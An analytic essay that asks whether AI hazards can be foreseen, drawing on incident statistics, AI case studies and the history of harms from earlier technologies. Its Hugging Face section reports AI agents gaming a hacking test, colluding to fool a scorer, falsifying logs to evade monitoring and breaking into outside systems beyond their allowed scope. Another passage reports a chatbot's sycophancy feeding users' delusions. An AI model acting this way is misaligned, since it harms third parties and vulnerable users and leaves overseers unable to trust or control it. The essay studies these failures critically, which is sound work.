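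The growth in entries is no better evidence for premise 1. An entry is one document's wording of a risk, so the same risk can appear many times. The rounded figures in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) work out to about 18 entries per document for the first release and about 67 for each of the nine documents added in April 2025. The pace at which AI produces hazards is unlikely to explain that jump, because some authors divide their subject more finely than others.

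The repository shows how incomplete individual lists are. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. Interactions between agents appear in only 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. Many hazards missing from one list are therefore already on another. But the repository contains only hazards that somebody has written down, so it cannot include an unforeseen one. At most, it shows that published worries about AI fit into about two dozen broad groups.

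### Estimating the chance of an unseen kind

Records of actual incidents would be a better guide than published worries, and statisticians can use them to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

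Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI incidents, and 30 kinds of incident appear in it only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. Imagine that any one of the 1,000 incidents had happened last. It would have been of a new kind only if none of the other 999 shared its kind, and that is true of exactly 30 incidents. If each of the next 100 incidents has a 3% chance of being of a new kind, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

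The method has worked well in software testing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated a fuzzer as an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. Each test input is an insect, and each path through the program is a species. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library, and after 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about one in 142,000. After 24 hours it had fallen to one in 1.3 million. An undiscovered fault that the testing tools could recognise would count as a new species, so the estimate also puts a ceiling on the chance that the next input exposes one.

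A tester without this estimate would probably decide when to stop by looking at the time since the last discovery. That was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which suggests stopping at 12 hours but continuing at 24. The estimates supported the opposite decisions. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, so it had almost run out of new ones, as we would eventually run out of new hazards if premise 1 were false. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate is accurate whatever the mix of common and rare species, so testers don't have to guess in advance how frequent each kind is.

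For AI hazards, the biggest difficulty is that the world changes, while the estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the 1,000 incidents all involved chatbots and half of all new incidents come to involve autonomous agents, the 3% applies only to the chatbot half. If a fifth of the agent incidents were of new kinds, the true figure would be 11.5%. Böhme had a similar problem on a smaller scale when he used related methods to forecast how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach. At ten minutes, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, much as criminals build on methods that have worked.

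This weakness is relevant to premise 1. Hughes and colleagues argue that a source with a fixed, learnable pattern cannot be endlessly novel, because an observer eventually learns the pattern. Applying the estimate to future AI hazards assumes that their source is fixed, and believers in open-ended hazards deny this. A low estimate would be good news about present systems but little evidence about later ones.

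The figure also depends on how fine the categories are. In the MIT repository, the rarest subdomain that Slattery and colleagues mention, AI welfare, appears in two documents. It seems, then, that no subdomain has occurred just once, which makes the estimated chance that the next entry needs a new subdomain zero. If each of the 1,725 entries is instead treated as its own kind, every kind has occurred once and the estimate is 100%. A figure for AI incidents would mean something only if whoever estimated it had first chosen a sensible rule for telling kinds apart, such as whether an existing safeguard would have worked.

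Böhme's guarantees cover only inputs that his fuzzer could generate. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, so it may leave out slow harms and successful secret attacks.

Even a perfect estimate of how often new kinds of incident occur would leave out their severity. Suppose that incidents usually cost $100,000, that 3% are of new kinds, and that one in a thousand of those new kinds costs $100 billion. The rare disasters add 0.03 × 0.001 × $100 billion = $3 million to the expected cost of each incident, so new kinds account for about 97% of all expected damage. If new kinds cost the same as old ones, they would account for 3% of the damage. A record with only 30 one-off incidents would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

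## Which AI harms were foreseen and which were not

Incident records are too patchy to show reliably how often new kinds of AI harm appear, but we can still test premise 1 by checking who had described a particular harm beforehand, and when. The four cases below are prominent, so they are not a representative sample. Three of them surprised many people. The fourth is a harm that many people predicted but that has mostly not occurred so far.

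### Sycophancy and delusions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.

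OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Some of its testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model, and the results of the tests it did run looked good.

Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier. In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants", models that pursue approval and nothing else. A team led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic measured the tendency in December 2022 and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. The delusions were also foreseen. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots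 would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. His main reason was that talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI psychosis" and the popularity of AI companions took most observers by surprise. That is probably true, but premise 1 is about what specialists could have described, and specialists had described both the cause and the effect. Sycophancy was foreseen, even though it appeared on none of the big threat lists.

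People underestimated how many users would confide in chatbots, and this new use turned a known flaw into a hazard. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year before.

The harm ChatGPT has done to its users' mental health is hard to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people a week, but many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. Families of users who killed themselves have sued the company. Whatever the total, California's definition of catastrophe would not cover it, because the harm is spread over a vast number of separate conversations.

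OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could withdraw the update quickly. It also promised to change its training methods and add guardrails for honesty. But reports of delusions continued long after April, so the rollback left much of the wider hazard in place.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The fullest outside account comes from two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test.

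The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a security flaw, which the agent must use to extract a hidden piece of data, the "flag". On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Some of these looked for ways to cheat through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and noticed traces of other agents there. One of them set up a message board in the store. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

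The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. However, they mistakenly inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Most of what followed came from this mistake. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, many of them aimed at fooling the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest.

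The agents targeted Hugging Face because they were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server release unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on the servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

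Much of this had been described in advance. Nearly every threat list included cyberattacks, and OpenAI was running the test because it expected its models to be good at hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for the model o1 had described a smaller version of the incident, in a hacking test whose target program failed to start. The model found a misconfigured interface on the machine running the test, started its own copy of the target and read the flag from it.

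Cooperation between agents had also been described. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) named collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI systems could fail, and the MIT repository had a category for such interactions by the end of 2025.

Even so, one of the investigators was badly surprised. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she began, after OpenAI had already announced the incident. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, that reports of them "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled, and that they wanted answer keys. She had not expected agents to give up their own chances to help others, or to put so much effort into falsifying logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had run a different command from the one recorded, in what looked like small trials.

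Cotra had been writing about deceptive AI for years, so her surprise is decent evidence that even specialists can't tell from lists of broad categories what to expect. By contrast, Mowshowitz, quoted in Platformer, thought the incident would have seemed "too on the nose" as a story on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Readers there already knew this kind of scenario, but they would have doubted that it could happen so neatly, with humans so slow to notice.

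OpenAI also had its own warnings, and by July the main failure was not acting on them. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. METR had also recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

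Whether the attack was a new kind of hazard depends on whether an existing safeguard would have stopped it. The agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If this claim is right, the attack was not a new kind of hazard, even though it involved 1,200 cooperating agents. However, checking OpenAI's claim was beyond the scope of the outside investigation. The falsified logs are also a reason to doubt the claim, because a monitor that reads a transcript can only catch what the transcript records.

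OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that they also got into other third-party environments. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the incident the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a human. Cotra feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression on a scale nobody has defined, though she had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

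OpenAI plans to tighten network access, confine agents more strictly, monitor their written reasoning, change how it trains them and centralise its response to incidents. Most of these safeguards are hazard-specific, and several are ordinary computer security measures that would have been sensible before July.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had helped to produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

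An analyst had given the chatbot intercepted communications and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a formal report, as The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts from CNN's reporting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

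CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to its questions, so some caution is needed. One source said the report "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* said it almost started World War III, a much bigger claim. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have been a serious provocation, but states have often contained worse ones.

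By 2026 it was widely known that chatbots state falsehoods with confidence, and concern about the military risks predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND examined how AI might raise the risk of nuclear war, including by giving leaders bad advice in a crisis. Yet none of the threat lists compared earlier includes this hazard. They concentrate on weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems that escape control, whereas in this case nobody attacked anyone and the AI did as the analyst asked.

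Somebody prevented the boarding by checking the evidence behind the report before acting on it, an old safeguard that works just as well against a careless analyst or a lying informant. By the safeguard rule, then, the false report was an old kind of hazard that now moves faster. The speed may still matter a great deal. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce more reports sooner, and one source said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon plans to give AI tools to all three million of its personnel, with no single set of guidelines for their use.

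### Elections and a forecast from 2021

AI manipulation of elections is the best-known false alarm. In January 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown described how language models could automate propaganda campaigns. A year later, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, with elections due in many countries.

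Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 guide lists election manipulation among the risks that people widely predicted to be imminent and that "have not materialized". People did attempt it in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. Regulators later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. When Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections, they found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

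Their verdict came before the American midterms of November 2026, so for now the forecast looks wrong about 2024 and 2025 and unsettled about 2026. A column that autumn in the technology newsletter Big Technology is weak evidence that the verdict still held. Its author, Alex Kantrowitz, expects an AI disaster and lists a catastrophic hack, an engineered pathogen and a war started over a false signal as likely forms. He doesn't mention elections, which would be odd if AI had visibly swung one, though a small effect on votes would be very hard to detect.

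Chatbots did become able to persuade voters. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a large shift for a single conversation. But voters have to choose to talk to a political chatbot, and few campaigns have found a way to get millions of them to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to foresee than its social effects, because the effects emerge from complicated interactions between a technology and the people who use it. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. Even if AI stopped improving today, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, its social impact in three to five years would be "anyone's guess".

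Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. He predicted ever larger models that handle both images and text, and chatbots popular with the public. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to become much more powerful and to divide the internet into ideological camps. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say the social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them.

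One essay is weak evidence. People remember Kokotajlo's forecast because its technical half came true, and equally careful forecasts that failed are harder to find. The social predictions about sycophancy and delusions were fairly accurate, too. The distinction between technical abilities and social effects also leaves out what AI systems are inclined to do. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, but was surprised by how they used that skill without being asked. Almost all the surprises on Cotra's list concern such inclinations.

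Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should give up "the false comfort of prediction" and build resilience. They add that their original essay stressed resilience against catastrophes and should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms. Sycophancy is one such harm.

### How severe the surprises have been

| Case | Earlier description | What people missed | Known harm | Response |
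|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and delusions, 2025 | Cotra (2021), Perez's team (2022), Østergaard (2023) | How many people would confide in a chatbot | Psychosis and suicides in which the chatbot's role is disputed | OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its training |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Reward hacking (2016), collusion between agents (2025) | Scale, cooperation and falsified logs | Break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and access to other third-party systems | OpenAI promised stricter isolation and monitoring |
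| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Geist and Lohn (2018) | How quickly a false finding could become an operation | None, but a near-confrontation | Officials rechecked the intelligence |
| Election manipulation | Researchers (2023), World Economic Forum (2024) | How little the ability would change results | Attempts, with no proven effect on a national result | A fine for the New Hampshire calls |

Read strictly, premise 1 requires hazards that specialists could not have described. This record offers almost no support for it, because somebody had already described each surprise. But such precursors are easy to find afterwards, since almost any accident will resemble some entry in the MIT repository. A warning is useful beforehand only if it stands out from the rest, and the warning about elections stood out far more than Østergaard's. The record gives much stronger support to the weaker claim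 that safeguards often fail to cover harms that specialists have already described. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it let agents share a package store in a hacking test.

None of the cases is known to have reached even California's threshold for a catastrophe. That alone is only slightly reassuring, because if one surprise in ten were catastrophic, there would still be about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that none of the three would be. Both sides should expect mild surprises at this stage.

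The record also does not support premise 2, that unlisted hazards carry a substantial share of catastrophic risk. Neither listed nor unlisted hazards have yet caused an AI catastrophe, so there are no cases from which to estimate that share. Criminals have often used AI for hacking, which the lists anticipated. Kantrowitz mentions a group that used several companies' models to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, but adds that no such attack has yet brought down a cornerstone institution.

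These surprises stayed mild for different reasons. OpenAI could recall its model because it hosted the model itself, and officials checked the ship report in time. The Hugging Face attack is more worrying because it faded largely without anyone stopping it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little useful information about the scorer on the servers. Agents with longer runs, or with a goal that the stolen data served, might well have continued.

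Later surprises will also come from more capable systems that have been given more to do, so the early ones may be a poor guide to their severity. Even if the early ones were a good guide, it would take about 300 surprises without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a hundred is catastrophic.

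## How often earlier technologies brought unforeseen catastrophes

AI's record is too short to show how bad its surprises might get. Older technologies have been in use for decades or centuries, so their history is the natural place to look for a base rate, meaning how often unforeseen catastrophes have happened before.

A count of such catastrophes needs to distinguish unintended, unforeseen and unheeded harms. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about the "unanticipated consequences" of deliberate action. By 1968 he was using "unanticipated" and "unintended" interchangeably, and most social scientists followed him. But a harm can be foreseen without being intended, as when a doctor prescribes chemotherapy knowing that the patient's hair will fall out. Nearly all harms from technology are unintended. Some are also unforeseen, and others are unheeded, meaning that someone warned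 of the harm and the people who could have acted did not. Officials who went ahead despite a warning have an obvious motive to call the result unforeseen.

A hazard can also go from unforeseen to foreseen over time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of 14 case histories, distinguishes ignorance, when nobody knows what the harm might be, from uncertainty, when people know the possible harm but not its probability. According to the collection, nobody knew until 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Anyone counting unforeseen catastrophes therefore has to choose a date and check whether the harm had been foreseen by then. The two most useful dates are when the technology came into use and when it first did large-scale harm.

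### Ten hazards from eight technologies

The warnings below are the earliest that historians usually cite, and older ones may exist.

| Hazard | In use from | First known warning | First large harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: ozone loss | 1930 | 1974 | Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985 | US aerosol ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Leaded petrol: lead poisoning | 1923 | 1922 | Damage to children's brains over several decades | Phase-out from the 1970s to 2021 |
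| Asbestos: scarred lungs (asbestosis) | 1879 | 1898 | About 50 deaths, reported in 1906 | British dust rules, 1931 |
| Asbestos: mesothelioma, a cancer | 1879 | 1955–60 | Deaths by the 1940s | British ban, decided in 1998 |
| Thalidomide: birth defects | 1957 | 1961 | About 10,000 babies, mostly 1957–62 | Withdrawal, 1961 |
| Nuclear weapons: fallout | 1945 | 1940 | Pacific test, 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
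| Nuclear weapons: nuclear winter | 1945 | 1982 | None so far | Arms cuts from 1987, largely for other reasons |
| Antibiotics: resistant bacteria | 1941 | 1940 | Hospital infections, late 1940s | British curbs on use in animal feed, 1970s |
| Fossil fuels: climate change | 1712 | 1896 for the warming, 1950s for the danger | European heatwave, 2003 | UN climate convention, 1992 |
| Electricity: shocks and fires | 1882 | 1753 | Deaths in American cities, 1880s | National Electrical Code, 1897 |

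People had described four of the ten hazards before the technology behind them came into use: lead poisoning, fallout, resistant bacteria and electric shock. By the time of the first large harm, eight had been described, all except thalidomide's birth defects and mesothelioma. In six of those eight cases, effective action came only after the harm, if at all. The exceptions were CFCs, which governments acted on partly in time, and nuclear winter, which has never happened.

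A threat list can still help if a hazard is added after the technology spreads but before the harm occurs. Identifying the hazard before the technology spreads matters more when nobody can undo the spread. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but the gases last so long in the air that scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until about 2066.

For three of the six hazards that were unforeseen at first use, the first warning took more than 40 years. ChatGPT is only about four years old, so it is too early to conclude that people have already described the worst hazards of general-purpose AI. But science now moves faster and far more people are looking for hazards, so warnings may come sooner than they did in the past.

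### Warnings that people ignored and warnings that nobody gave

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed both leaded petrol and CFCs. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the new petrol went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that it could be a serious menace to public health. Five workers died at a New Jersey refinery in 1924. In 1926, after a study of 252 people that lasted only months, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, though it cautioned that wider use might change that conclusion. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by a combined 824 million points. The European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers nine ignored health hazards, including leaded petrol, and concludes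 that there was more than enough evidence for much earlier action on all of them.

CFCs, by contrast, were safer than the refrigerants they replaced, which could poison people or explode. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling a CFC and blowing out a candle with it. In 1973 James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about the ozone layer a year later. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*, people already feared in 1970 and 1971 that supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Specialists therefore knew about this kind of harm but had not connected it with CFCs.

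Asbestos is the clearest case of neglected warnings. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the dust's "evil effects" in 1898. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the claim, and a government inquiry in 1906 left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918, North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers (Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*). In 1930 a British study of 363 workers found asbestosis in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

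Asbestos was a known hazard, but mesothelioma was a surprise. The disease appears about 40 years after a person first breathes the dust, and a few months of exposure can be enough to cause it. In South Africa in the late 1950s, researchers who traced 47 cases found earlier exposure in 45 of them. Safeguards designed only to prevent asbestosis, which usually takes ten years of exposure or more, would have missed people who worked in a factory for one summer. Gee and Greenberg cite estimates that asbestos will kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over 35 years. Murray (1990), in *Asbestos*, is more forgiving and writes that the harm "gradually became apparent" over the century. That is fair for the cancers but hard to reconcile with the record on asbestosis.

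The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it within a fortnight. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. A general rule required sellers to show that their product was safe, so she could block the drug without having to predict the deformities, which nobody had yet described.

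In a memorandum of March 1940, before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that wind would spread radioactive material and kill civilians. But an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nuclear winter was recognized much later. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, but Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first detailed warning about the smoke only in 1982. By then the nuclear powers had built more than 50,000 warheads without seriously considering the question. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that over five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, though other researchers think much less smoke would reach the upper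 atmosphere.

Researchers found in 1940 that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and Alexander Fleming warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

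Climate change is harder to classify, because the first person to calculate the effect welcomed it. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 5°C. He expected the doubling to take thousands of years and to make cold countries more pleasant. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told oil executives that warming could melt the ice caps and submerge New York. Annual emissions have grown by more than half since governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992.

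### Why the count does not give a rate

The table includes only hazards that turned out to be real, so its count of ten cannot show how often a new technology brings a catastrophe. The European Environment Agency acknowledges a similar limit. It chose all 14 of its original cases as examples of harm that governments had once missed, and it left out thalidomide and lead. Most of the people who wrote the cases had also taken part in the disputes they describe. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole.

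A fairer way to estimate the rate is to start from a list of technologies compiled for another purpose. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Their list includes the three-masted sailing ship. After 1492, such ships carried smallpox and other diseases to the Americas, where about 55 million people, a tenth of humanity, had died by 1600, according to a 2019 estimate by Alexander Koch and colleagues. War and enslavement killed many of them, but no shipbuilder could have foreseen the epidemics. The list also includes the domestication of animals, and measles descends from a cattle virus. If only these two technologies count as having brought unforeseen catastrophes, the rate is 2 in 24, or about 8%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 27%.

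Even that range depends on judgements that a reader could reasonably reject. Both examples come from before anyone knew that germs cause disease, so they are poor guides to what modern specialists could foresee. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity since 1900. If thousands of deaths are enough, thalidomide and mesothelioma both qualify, but neither would meet California's definition of a catastrophe, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. The base rate can be almost anything from zero upwards, depending on the scale and period chosen.

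Hindsight distorts the count in the other direction because, as with the AI cases, a precursor is easy to find once the disaster is known. Deane's report looks prophetic today, but asbestos work was one of four dusty trades she singled out that year, and the government was also receiving other inspectors' reports. The European Environment Agency tells readers to judge past decisions by "the spirit of the times", which is good advice but hard to follow.

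If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so surviving records would contain no extinctions whether the risk had been tiny or considerable. Near misses are more informative. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen pointed out that chemists might easily have used bromine instead of chlorine in CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists had the knowledge or instruments to deal with it. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, likewise credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of ending the threat.

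New technologies sometimes bring large harms that nobody described at the start, but the rate is very uncertain. Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century from unforeseen human-made risks is a personal judgement, and no historical count could confirm it.

### How many warnings were false

Ignoring warnings would be sensible if most of them were wrong. To test the idea that precaution produces many false alarms, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They judged only four to be real false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

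Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes four false alarms. American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and held back food irradiation that could have killed germs. In 1976 they also tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine and some died from its side effects.

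The swine flu decision was less foolish than it now looks. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The programme's budget was $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination could prevent all the damage from a similar pandemic, the programme was financially worthwhile if the chance of one was above about 3.5%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, since in the 1957 pandemic only a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. Stockpiling would still have avoided most of the harm from the false alarm.

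About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third the evidence was unsettled, and under 5% were false alarms. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to more than a third. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes. He thinks such loose criteria may explain why they found so few false alarms.

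The definition also leaves out false alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of overregulation, but a minister deciding which warnings to believe needs to know how many are wrong, whether or not they led to regulation. The study shows that people who complain about false alarms often pick poor examples. But because its 88 cases came from lists of supposed false alarms, they cannot be used to estimate what share of all warnings prove true, or how likely the next warning about AI is to be true.

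When a precaution works, the warning can look false afterwards. The European Environment Agency mentions the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, as a possible false alarm. Firms and governments spent enormous sums fixing their software, and little went wrong. Some countries that spent much less also had few problems, so much of the money was probably unnecessary, but nobody knows exactly how much.

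### Did earlier technologies become safe layer by layer?

Zaremba, writing for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that general-purpose technologies such as fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet brought real risks while institutions raced to catch up. He is hopeful because, he argues, societies made fire and electricity safe by adding one layer of protection after another. "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", he writes, and AI will need the same work, done much faster.

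Electricity fits his account well. Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in view of a crowd, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous wires. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, was founded in 1894, and the National Electrical Code followed in 1897. Although this was a success, the code came 15 years after Pearl Street opened, too late to protect people who worked with the early wiring.

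Two of Zaremba's four examples do little to support his argument. He doesn't explain which layers made the printing press safe, and the internet is still full of security holes. He also leaves out the steam engine, which economists usually treat as a model general-purpose technology. Its boilers used to explode. One explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, and American engineers published a national boiler code within ten years. Engineers made steam engines safe against explosions, but the slower, global hazard from the carbon dioxide released by burning coal in them grew for two centuries.

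Boiler explosions and electric shocks were local and frequent, and their causes were obvious, so engineers could learn from each accident while the rest of society carried on. People could not learn from ozone loss and climate change in this way until the damage was well advanced. Some AI harms, such as the incidents in which agents deleted companies' code, resemble boiler explosions. History gives good reason to expect that people will learn to control harms of this kind, but much less reason to expect it for harms that are slow, global or hard to trace.

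Most of the layers were also hazard-specific safeguards. Insulation stops shocks and some fires but does nothing in a flood. Fire brigades come closer to general resilience because they also attend floods and road crashes. Zaremba's history is therefore mainly evidence that specific safeguards can catch up with a recognised hazard. It barely tests premise 4, that general measures reduce harm from hazards nobody has named.

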